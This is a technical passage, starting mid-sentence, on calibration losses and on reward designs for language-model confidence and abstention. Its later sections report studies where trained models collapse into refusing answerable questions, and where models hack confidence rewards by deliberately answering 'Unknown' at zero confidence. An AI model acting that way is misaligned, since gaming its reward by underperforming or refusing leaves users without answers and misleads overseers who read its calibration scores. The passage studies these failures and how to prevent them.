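With γ = 3, the gradient of focal loss is about the same size as that of cross-entropy at p = 0.25 but only 0.004 times as large at p = 0.9, so training nearly stops raising the correct class's probability once that class is well ahead. The last layer's weights did end up smaller than under cross-entropy. The researchers also proved that focal loss is an upper bound on a quantity that includes −γH(p), the same kind of entropy term that Pereyra and colleagues added explicitly. Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, derive a similar bound but suggest that calibration improves because focal loss makes the loss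 surface less sharply curved.

Mukhoti and colleagues observed that the focal-loss networks were also less confident on images they classified correctly. The entropy of the networks' outputs on misclassified test images was only marginally higher.

### What it did to calibration

The table gives each network's ECE before temperature scaling, with the best temperature, T, in brackets. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by T after training, which leaves the chosen class unchanged. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, so the T that minimizes ECE on held-out data indicates whether a network was overconfident or underconfident. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain photographs in 100 and 200 classes, and SST contains film-review sentences that a text network labels as positive or negative. The focal loss here used γ = 5 when p was below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise.

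| Data | Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.044 (2.5) | 0.030 (0.9) | 0.016 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.175 (2.1) | 0.078 (1.1) | 0.045 (1.1) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.153 (1.4) | 0.152 (0.7) | 0.018 (1.0) |
| SST | Tree-LSTM | 0.074 (1.8) | 0.048 (1.2) | 0.092 (0.7) |

Focal loss greatly reduced ECE on the image datasets, with almost no change in accuracy. On SST it made calibration worse, because the network went from overconfident to underconfident. With γ fixed at 3, ECE on SST reached 0.16. Label smoothing also turned overconfidence into underconfidence on Tiny-ImageNet, where the best temperature fell from 1.4 with cross-entropy to 0.7. This change can't be seen from ECE alone, which was almost the same for both methods.

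If focal loss mainly lowers confidence everywhere, a single temperature applied after ordinary training should do about as well. Mukhoti and colleagues tested 11 combinations of data and network, and cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling had a lower ECE than focal loss alone in eight of them. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, for example, the ECE was 0.034 with temperature scaling and 0.045 with focal loss. But when both methods were followed by temperature scaling, focal loss had the lower ECE in all 11, sometimes by very little. So a uniform cut in confidence explains most of the improvement but probably not all of it. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) attributes the benefit partly to the entropy effect and suggests that giving more weight to difficult examples also contributes.

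### Why the best focal-loss output is too low

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a model that minimized focal loss perfectly would still choose the most probable class, so the loss is sound for classification. But for any γ above 0, focal loss is not a strictly proper scoring rule, and this ideal model would generally output the wrong probabilities.

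The two-class case shows why. Suppose that the first class has a true probability η and the model gives it an output probability q. The average loss is:

$$-\eta\,(1-q)^{\gamma}\log q \;-\; (1-\eta)\,q^{\gamma}\log(1-q)$$

When γ = 2 and η = 0.906, reporting the true value gives an average loss of 0.183. Nearly all of this comes from the 9.4% of cases in which the second class is correct, because the factor (1 − q)² almost eliminates the loss in the others. Reporting 0.70 instead greatly reduces the loss in those rare cases and adds little in the others, so the average loss falls to its minimum of 0.085.

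The relationship also works in reverse. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found a formula that recovers the true probability of each class from the ideal model's outputs:

$$\eta_i = \frac{h(p_i)}{\sum_k h(p_k)}, \qquad h(v) = \frac{v}{(1-v)^{\gamma} - \gamma(1-v)^{\gamma-1}\,v\log v}$$

For outputs of 0.70 and 0.30 with γ = 2, h is 2.919 and 0.301, so the true probability of the first class is 2.919 / (2.919 + 0.301) = 0.906. The same calculation for other outputs gives:

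| Output probability | True probability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.748 |
| 0.70 | 0.906 |
| 0.80 | 0.976 |
| 0.90 | 0.997 |

The ideal two-class model gives an output above 0.8 only when the true probability is above 0.976. The number of errors with outputs above 0.8 would therefore fall sharply, even though the model makes the same choices as before. Because the true probability always rises with the output, the model also ranks its answers in the same order as a calibrated one, so AUROC doesn't change. The loss alone is enough to cause this underconfidence across the board.

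With two classes, the ideal model is underconfident unless its output is exactly even or completely certain. With more classes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that it is underconfident whenever its top output is above 0.5 and below 1. The model can be overconfident when the top output is low, mainly when there are many classes and γ is small.

The recovery formula has no parameters to tune, needs no extra data and never changes the chosen class. On an artificial problem with known probabilities, it removed nearly all the error, while temperature scaling did not. Its effect on real networks is less predictable because they may not reach the ideal solution. Under standard training, the formula lowered ECE on SVHN, a large set of house-number photos, but raised it on CIFAR-10.

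### How a biased loss can improve calibration

Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained with focal loss were better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy. This is consistent with the theory, because overfitting makes a model overconfident on new data, and focal loss can offset that by making the model underconfident relative to the frequencies in its training data. The two errors cancel if they are about the same size.

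Komisarenko and Kull (2024) proved in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied after a fixed function that raises confidence. Training calibrates the raised probabilities to the training data, so the model's actual outputs, taken before the function is applied, are too low.

For common values of γ, the function acts roughly like a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5. Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on new data. Multiplying the two gives about 1, so the focal-loss network needs no correction. This arithmetic is only approximate. The equivalent temperature depends on the number of classes, and Komisarenko and Kull's own cross-entropy networks needed temperatures of only 1.4 to 1.7.

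Their experiments give clearer support. They trained ResNet-50 with several values of γ and found the temperature that minimized ECE for each, averaging over five runs:

| γ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

On all three datasets, the networks went from overconfident to underconfident as γ increased. The γ at which they were calibrated varied by dataset, from somewhere between 1 and 3 on CIFAR-10 to about 3 on Tiny-ImageNet. If focal loss had taught the networks how likely they were to be wrong, raising γ further shouldn't have made them underconfident.

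The cancellation account also predicts that focal loss will help most where overfitting is worst. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where the best γ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110. When they gave the largest network only a tenth of the training data, the best γ rose to 3. Focal loss had a higher ECE than cross-entropy on SVHN, which has more data, and on most of 30 additional datasets. The recovery formula's mixed results also fit this account, since removing the underconfidence helps only if there is little overconfidence for it to offset.

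The theory may not describe networks that memorize their training labels. Mukhoti and colleagues note that when every training image has a single certain label, focal loss is also lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1. The proven bias appears only when identical inputs, or inputs the network can't tell apart, have different labels. In a network that can fit every label exactly, slower weight growth better explains the lower confidence. That mechanism doesn't identify likely mistakes either, because smaller logits lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

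### Losses that push in both directions

If the problem is a fixed downward push, a better loss would adjust the push to each example. Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) proposed dual focal loss, which adds the probability of a competing class to the factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dual}} = -(1 - p + r)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here r is the largest output probability below that of the correct class. Suppose the correct class has p = 0.5 and γ = 2. Focal loss is 0.17 however the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Dual focal loss is 0.21 if nine other classes share it equally, and 0.68 if one of them has 0.49. Training with dual focal loss therefore does more to separate the correct class from a close rival, which raises confidence and counteracts the underconfidence that focal loss produces.

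With ResNet-50, this reduced ECE from 0.016 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.045 to 0.011 on CIFAR-100. With the deeper ResNet-110, it reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.086 to 0.029. The best temperature was 1.0 for all ten combinations of dataset and network, so the networks were neither clearly overconfident nor clearly underconfident. But Tao and colleagues used only one random seed, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

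Part of the improvement comes from a weaker push. When Tao and colleagues replaced r with a constant 0.1 on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 0.016 to 0.012, but with 0.2 it rose to 0.021. Setting r to the rival's probability worked much better than either constant, so adjusting r to each example seems to matter. But this adjustment doesn't respond directly to confident errors. When the network chooses a wrong class, that class has a higher probability than the correct one, so the definition of r excludes it.

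In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) revise label smoothing in a similar way. They criticize the standard method for smoothing every example by the same rule and addressing only overconfidence. Their version varies the amount of smoothing with the size of the network's internal features and detects both overconfidence and underconfidence. They report lower ECE on several image benchmarks with no loss of accuracy.

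### When the data or the model changes

Lower confidence may be useful if a model will face harder data than it was trained on. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested this on eight tasks, including chest X-rays from different hospitals, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new places. They trained 420 models and compared cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, the entropy penalty, and the last two combined.

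Without later correction, the combination of label smoothing and the entropy penalty had the lowest ECE on the changed data in seven of the eight tasks. In two of them, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone. But the combination often worsened calibration on data like the training set, as a uniform cut in confidence would. For example, if a classifier's average confidence is 0.90 on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but it is right on 90% of the familiar ones and 70% of the unfamiliar ones, it is overconfident only on the unfamiliar ones. Lowering its average confidence to 0.75 on both, without teaching it to tell them apart, reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.05 on unfamiliar images but increases it from 0 to 0.15 on familiar ones.

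The advantage also disappeared once Roschewitz and colleagues applied temperature scaling or a similar correction, after which none of the special losses consistently beat cross-entropy. They conclude that developers who plan to recalibrate a model after training don't need these losses. The results of Mukhoti and colleagues wouldn't support a conclusion that strong, but Roschewitz and colleagues used more varied data and more realistic changes.

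Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the same penalties in a language model. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 3,000 questions and was trained on its own answers. They then measured its output probabilities on 600 multiple-choice questions. The model was so overconfident at the start that any penalty would have improved its raw ECE, so they first chose a temperature that calibrated the original model and kept it fixed. Drift is the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at the end. The last column shows ECE after applying a new temperature, chosen without using any correct answers.

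| Training loss | Drift | AUROC | ECE, original temperature | ECE, new temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| With entropy penalty | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.147 | 0.094 |

The original model had an AUROC of 0.711, and accuracy stayed between 56% and 58% throughout. The entropy penalty almost exactly offset the extra confidence from self-training and left discrimination about the same. Focal loss lowered confidence too far, making the model clearly underconfident, but a single new temperature corrected most of this. Both results fit the view that these penalties mainly change the overall level of confidence.

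The AUROC for focal loss was 0.038 higher than for cross-entropy, while the spread across three runs was about 0.01 for each. A uniform cut in confidence can't explain that gain, so focal loss also improved discrimination in this model.

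## When language models respond with blanket doubt or refusal to answer

Cross-entropy, focal loss and label smoothing all reward a classifier for raising the probability of the correct class, at least up to a point. A penalty that applies only to wrong answers has no such counterweight. Suppose a language model states a confidence q, a wrong answer costs q², and a right answer earns nothing extra for confidence. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average cost is:

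$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}] = (1-p)\,q^2$$

The expected penalty is lowest at a stated confidence of q = 0 whenever the chance of being right, p, is below 1. The best report is therefore 0 whether an answer has a 90% or a 30% chance of being right. In the hundred-question example, stating 0 for every answer would eliminate confident errors but give an ECE of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.50.

The penalty lowers confidence faster where mistakes are more common. Its gradient is 2(1 − p)q, which at equal confidence is seven times as large on the hard questions as on the easy ones. If the model can already distinguish hard questions from easy ones, stopping training early could leave its confidence usefully higher on the easy ones, but further training removes the difference.

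### A collapse of confidence in a small experiment

Nair and Sinaga (2025) report such a collapse in *Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision*. They trained a small network to sort points from two interlocking crescents into two classes. A separate output gave the network's confidence, and α set the strength of a penalty on confident errors.

| α | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
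|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.947 | 0.410 | 0.541 |
| 0.1 | 0.949 | 0.324 | 0.623 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.195 | 0.752 |
| 1.0 | 0.941 | 0.130 | 0.816 |

In every row, ECE is almost exactly accuracy minus mean confidence, so nearly all the miscalibration is underconfidence. The network classified about 94% of the points correctly, but its confidence was 0.13.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. With α = 0, nothing trains the confidence output, so the starting value of 0.41 is arbitrary. The published loss is also two-sided. It penalizes low confidence in right answers a quarter as heavily as high confidence in wrong ones. A network that is right 94.7% of the time would minimize that loss by reporting a confidence of about 0.82, so something other than the stated loss, perhaps a fault in the training, must have pushed confidence down to 0.13. A revised version of the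 method reached a mean confidence of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.070.

Nair and Sinaga draw a much broader conclusion, that labels of "right" and "wrong" can't teach a network confidence that is both calibrated and varied. They argue that each label carries at most one bit of information, and that a right answer gets the same label whether its chance of being right was 60% or 90%. That is true of a single answer, but training uses many. Of the answers with a 60% chance of being right, 40% turn out wrong, so a proper scoring rule such as squared error gives the best average score to a confidence of 0.6. Their proof that confidence collapses includes only the right answers and omits the wrong ones, which would lower confidence.

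The paper's own results also count against the claim. It includes a proof that the true probability minimizes the Brier score. On synthetic medical data, a network trained on binary labels met both of the paper's criteria, with an expected calibration error of 0.019 (the limit was 0.1) and a standard deviation of confidence of 0.202 (the minimum was 0.15). Every method failed on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but the networks there were more than 99% accurate. Even a perfectly calibrated model would fail at that accuracy, because the standard deviation of its confidence would be at most 0.10. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method is another counterexample, since it calibrated a language model's stated confidence using only right-or-wrong outcomes.

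### Penalizing errors and allowing abstention

For language models, developers can penalize the wrong answer itself and let the model abstain at no cost. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and an abstention earns 0. The average reward for answering is:

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda$$

Answering has a positive expected score only if p, the chance of being right, is above λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The computer scientist C. K. Chow derived this threshold in 1970. It is 50% when λ = 1, 75% when λ = 3, and 90% when λ = 9. The model doesn't have to state a confidence, but its decision to answer or abstain works like a confidence report with only two possible values.

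Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue for penalizing confident errors when grading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They found that most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

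Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, because the harm a mistake does depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. If the prompt gives the penalty, a model can guess when there is none and abstain when it is high.

They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading this lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the penalty, the method improved every model's score at every penalty from 0 to 9. (At 0, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

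Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better never answering. They abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. These were leading models in late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Results were similar on the 2025 version of the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which covered more models. At λ = 1, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones.

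So the usual fault in deployed models is that they answer too much, and a penalty on errors is a reasonable way to grade them. Using the same rule as a training reward is riskier. In the hundred-question example with λ = 3, the scores are:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | 66 − 102 = −36 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 54 | 6 | 54 − 18 = +36 |

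The best policy requires the model to tell easy questions from hard ones. Until it learns to do so, it can only become more or less likely to answer all questions. Each small drop in that likelihood loses a little on the easy questions and gains twice as much on the hard ones, so training pushes the model toward abstaining on everything, even though a better policy exists. With λ = 1, answering everything would score +32, and training wouldn't push the model this way.

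### Why a silent model may stay silent

A model that abstains too much might be expected to recover as training continues, since it is missing rewards on the easy questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why this may take extremely long. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the log-odds of answering, so that s = 1/(1 + e^−v). The reward's gradient with respect to v is:

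$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dv} = s(1-s)\,\bigl[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda\bigr]$$

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when s is 0.5, but only about 0.0001 when s is 0.0001. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no signal to answer more often, because it produces hardly any right answers for training to reinforce.

Developers usually expect a second force to prevent such extremes. They add a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's outputs and the original model's. This acts as an anchor to the original behavior. But for the choice between answering and abstaining, its gradient contains the same factor:

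$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dv} = s(1-s)\,(v - v_0)$$

Here v₀ is the original model's log-odds of answering. As the model answers less often, the distance v − v₀ grows slowly while s(1 − s) shrinks much faster, so the pull toward the original model fades along with the reward gradient.

The anchor's total penalty is also limited. Suppose the original model answers 95% of the time in the hundred-question example. With λ = 3, it loses 0.34 per question on average. A model that never answers has a KL divergence of log(1/0.05) = 3.0 from the original, but with β = 0.01, a typical value, that subtracts only 0.03, so never answering still scores higher.

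Che and colleagues show that the collapse needs three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, the model must choose between answering and abstaining during training, and its decisions on different questions must depend on shared parameters. If each question had its own parameter, the model would learn to answer the easy ones and skip the hard ones. With shared parameters, learning to abstain on hard questions also makes the model abstain on easy ones.

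They also derive how fast this happens. Let L be the average loss per question, which is the mean training reward with its sign reversed. When answers are rare, L is roughly proportional to how often the model answers. The gradient on the shared tendency to answer is about L, and a change in that tendency changes L in proportion to L itself. This gives:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx -L^2, \qquad L(t) \approx \frac{1}{t + 1/L(0)}$$

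The full proof allows the other parameters to change too, and bounds L between multiples of 1/(t log² t) and 1/t over a limited period. During that period, a developer would see the mean reward climb from a negative value toward zero. The reward rises because the model answers less, although the curve looks like steady improvement. The number of confident errors would fall for the same reason.

The way developers compute the training signal can change the effective penalty for wrong answers. GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group of responses to a question. Suppose that seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. The answer's signal is then +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. The effective penalty becomes 1, and the threshold for answering falls to 50%. With λ = 4.5, the designer wants the model to answer only when its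 chance of being right is above 82%, but training now also encourages answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right.

### Testing the collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested their account on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They mixed questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be either answer or refuse, which let the researchers directly read its probability of answering. They trained all the model's weights, without dividing by the standard deviation.

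On 500 held-out questions that the model answered well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and was below 0.00003 by step 8,000. This happened in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had not erased the answers.

The reward signal from questions that the model usually got wrong caused the collapse. When the researchers removed that signal in a control run and changed nothing else, the median probability of answering stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient measured zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

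In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, the collapse was temporary. Before training, the model abstained on about half the questions it could answer, and by step 10 it abstained on almost all of them. It continued to do so for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. By about step 7,900, its median probability of answering was 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still refused many questions. The theory predicts a late recovery, but few developers would continue a run through thousands of steps without progress.

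The design of these experiments makes a collapse more likely. Answering every question was a losing strategy on this data, and the model had to decide whether to abstain in its first token, before it could reason about the question. Che and colleagues didn't test refusals that a model writes freely.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a more natural setting. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve grade-school math problems and end with either a number or "I don't know". Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering everything should break even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They then trained it for 100 steps at penalties below and above this value.

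| Penalty λ | Accuracy at which answering pays | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Its chance of solving those was probably above 90%, so under that reward it should have answered most of them. Che and colleagues' account predicts this when hard and easy problems share parameters.

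The run with a penalty of 2.9 is more surprising because the model kept answering even though its original accuracy of 70% was too low to make answering worthwhile. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that the outcome depends on whether the model learns to abstain faster than it gets better at the problems. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75%, which made answering worthwhile. With a penalty of 9.4, that accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% needed, before the models stopped answering. The model that kept answering was also somewhat selective. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight before training, and on 1% of the others.

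Their main experiments test more directly whether a model improves before it stops making attempts, using a task where it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. On the problems of interest, the correct verdict earned a reward only if a program accepted the accompanying derivation, while the other verdict always earned a fixed reward. In control runs, the correct verdict was rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start but no benefit from better derivations. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the break-even point, five of the runs with checked derivations kept giving the correct verdict most of the time and two were undecided, while all nine control runs collapsed. Improvement during training can therefore prevent this collapse, but only if it comes before the attempts disappear.

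### Ways to keep the model answering

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also gives a confidence c, and its reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

$$R = \alpha y + 1 - (y - c)^2, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The developer applies a threshold only once the model is deployed, for example by withholding every answer with a confidence below 0.75. The model can't raise its reward by declining to answer, and a confidence that is too low still produces a gradient toward the true value. RLCR uses nearly the same reward, with a correctness bonus of 1. The larger bonus keeps some incentive to be right even when the chance of success is close to zero.

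In simulations with λ = 4.5 and a strong signal of difficulty, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions. The model trained to abstain answered none, while the model trained to report confidence answered 44.2% and achieved 97% of the best possible policy's score. At λ = 1, neither method led the model to refuse every question, because the average chance of being right was 55%.

The repair also worked on real models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of questions answered after applying the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% of questions answered, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. But a probe read this confidence from the model's activations, and the model did not state it. RLCR's results suggest that a similar reward can work for stated confidence too.

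A developer who wants the model itself to abstain could introduce the penalty gradually. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model under generous rewards until its derivations improved, then cut the reward. At the reduced reward, the original model fell to between 4% and 15% correct verdicts, while the model with the earlier training stayed at 67% or above in all three runs. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small λ and raising it as accuracy improves, but they tested the schedule only on the logic task.

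Even a penalty of 1 can be too high early in training. *KARL* (2026) reports an "abstention trap" under this reward. Many early groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores higher than answering in those groups. Once every response in a group abstains, the rewards are all the same and the model stops learning from that question.

Other studies had more success with λ = 1. The TruthRL method (Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward, and Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, credit it with a 19.1% reduction in hallucinations. Che and colleagues suggest that the training data in such studies may not have made answering a losing choice on average. If so, TruthRL's success is compatible with the trap that *KARL* describes, because the outcome depends on how often the model is right when training begins.

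Pan and colleagues adjust the reward according to each question's difficulty. Their method, TIAR, samples eight responses and calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers that are right. It then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for abstaining, so abstaining gains 0.67 if one of six attempts is right and loses 0.67 if five are. The threshold remains at 50%, but the adjustment strengthens the incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it.

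This adjustment addresses the weakness in the ordinary rule by directly discouraging abstention on easy questions. In the hundred-question example, it would average −0.8 on the 60 easy questions and +0.4 on the 40 hard ones, which on balance favors answering. It can't help when all eight responses to a question are abstentions, because p̂ is then undefined and TIAR makes no adjustment.

TIAR's measured benefit is small. Pan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions with no good answer. They scored abstention by F1, which combines the share of the model's abstentions that were justified with the share of necessary abstentions it made. In an ablation, TIAR beat the ordinary reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, with nearly the same accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%), and each setting had only one run. Reducing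 the adjustment to 0.3 times its strength made both F1 and accuracy collapse.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) revisits the idea of stating the required confidence in the prompt. An earlier method trained a model with randomly chosen targets and matching penalties, but the size of the reward did little to distinguish one target from another. This fits Che and colleagues' finding that dividing by the standard deviation can erase the penalty. The newer method, RLEC, follows a schedule of targets chosen to strengthen that signal while keeping training stable, and it produced a single model that abstains differently at different targets. Such a model is also easier to check for blanket refusal. When the prompt says that errors carry no penalty, the model should answer every question, and the penalty can't explain any refusals that remain.

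## The case that penalties teach a model to manage its score

Under a reward for calibrated confidence, a model has no separate option to abstain, but it can still avoid the penalty by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, as model (d) does. It then improves its score by changing its answers, without learning more about how likely it is to be right.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyzes the opposite distortion, in which models inflate their reported confidence despite a proper scoring rule, and classes it as an adversarial form of the same law. Tan and colleagues study the downward version, confidence reward hacking. They work out which rewards let a model score higher this way, then train language models on rewards that do and rewards that don't. Damani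 and colleagues had seen the behavior only in a toy task.

### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence c. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c). If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward is:

$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

They require three properties:

- Interpretability: f(c) rises with c and g(c) falls, so confidence pays when the answer is right and costs when it is wrong.
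- Proper scoring: for every p, E(c, p) is highest at c = p.
- Best effort: E(p, p), the average reward for an accurately reported attempt, rises with p.

Interpretability follows from proper scoring, so the other two do the work. Best effort is the property that rules out deliberate failure, and it has a simple test. Differentiating E(p, p) gives

$$\frac{d}{dp}E(p,p) = f(p) - g(p) + \bigl[p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p)\bigr]$$

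Under a proper scoring rule, the average reward peaks at c = p, so the bracketed term is zero. The model therefore maximizes its reward by giving its best effort, as long as a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. The reward for a right answer, f, rises with stated confidence and the reward for a wrong one, g, falls, so the gap between them is smallest near c = 0, and a developer only needs to check it there. When the bonus for correctness is fixed, this is the condition Damani and colleagues derived.

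### Why doubling the Brier term breaks the reward

Consider a family of rewards that subtract k times the squared error from correctness:

$$f(c) = 1 - k(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -kc^2, \qquad E(p,p) = p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With k = 1, which Tan and colleagues call Brier-1, this is the RLCR reward, and a model with chance p of being right can average at most p². With k = 2, or Brier-2, the maximum is 2p² − p. Both rewards are proper, so a model that attempts a question does best by stating its true chance of being right. But at p = 0.3, an honest attempt under Brier-2 earns −0.12 on average, while answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

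In general, an attempt scores better than giving up only if p is above 1 − 1/k. For Brier-2 the break-even point is 50%, as it is for an abstention reward that subtracts 1 for a wrong answer. A developer who doubles the calibration term to improve calibration therefore also gives the model an incentive to skip every question it would probably get wrong.

The hundred-question example shows the effect. Model (a) answers every question and accurately states its confidence as 0.9 or 0.3, while model (d) writes "unknown" on the 40 hard questions.

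| Reward | Model (a) | Model (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier score | −0.138 | −0.054 |
| Correctness minus Brier (Brier-1) | 0.522 | 0.486 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier (Brier-2) | 0.384 | 0.432 |

Only Brier-1 gives a higher score to a model that tries. The Brier score alone is worse than Brier-2, because an honest attempt earns −p(1 − p), which is below zero unless the answer is certain. Even an attempt with a 90% chance of success loses 0.09 on average, so a model would score higher by deliberately failing the easy questions as well.

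### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, using two math datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, and two versions of HotpotQA. They trained only Qwen2.5-3B on all four. In HotpotQA-Modified, they removed two of the ten paragraphs that come with each question. A question counts as easy if both removed paragraphs were irrelevant, medium if one was needed for the answer, and hard if both were needed.

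When the reward was the Brier score or the logarithmic rule alone, accuracy fell to 1% or less in every experiment. For Qwen2.5-3B, ECE fell to about 0.005, which is the lowest confidence the scale allowed. On BigMath, the same model had started with an accuracy of 25% and an ECE of 0.70. After training, it was almost perfectly calibrated by the usual measure and no longer made confident errors, but it gave almost no right answers.

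Rewards that include correctness produced a subtler result. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA-Modified. The Log-1 reward combines correctness with the logarithmic rule, and its break-even point is about 65%.

| Reward | Accuracy: easy | Medium | Hard | All | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.53 |
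| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.75 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 28.6% | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.89 |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.97 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, every confidence measure improves while accuracy gets worse. A developer who looked only at the last three columns would choose Log-1, which answers fewer than one question in ten correctly. As in model (d), AUROC rises because a large group of wrong answers at confidence 0 is easy to rank below everything else. Accuracy minus the Brier score is highest for Brier-1, at 0.213, compared with 0.168 for Brier-2 and 0.054 for Log-1.

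As the theory predicts, the model lost a larger share of its right answers on harder questions when trained with Brier-2 instead of on correctness only. It lost 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones.

Tan and colleagues illustrate how this happened with hand-picked examples from the last step of Brier-2 training, showing eight responses to each of three questions. On one question, the model names the same production company all eight times, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. On another, it gives up all eight times, with replies such as "Unknown" or "Not provided" and a confidence of 0. On the third, it gives up six times and guesses twice, at 60 and 70. None of the 24 responses has a confidence between 0 and 60, which fits a reward that makes attempts worthwhile only above 50%.

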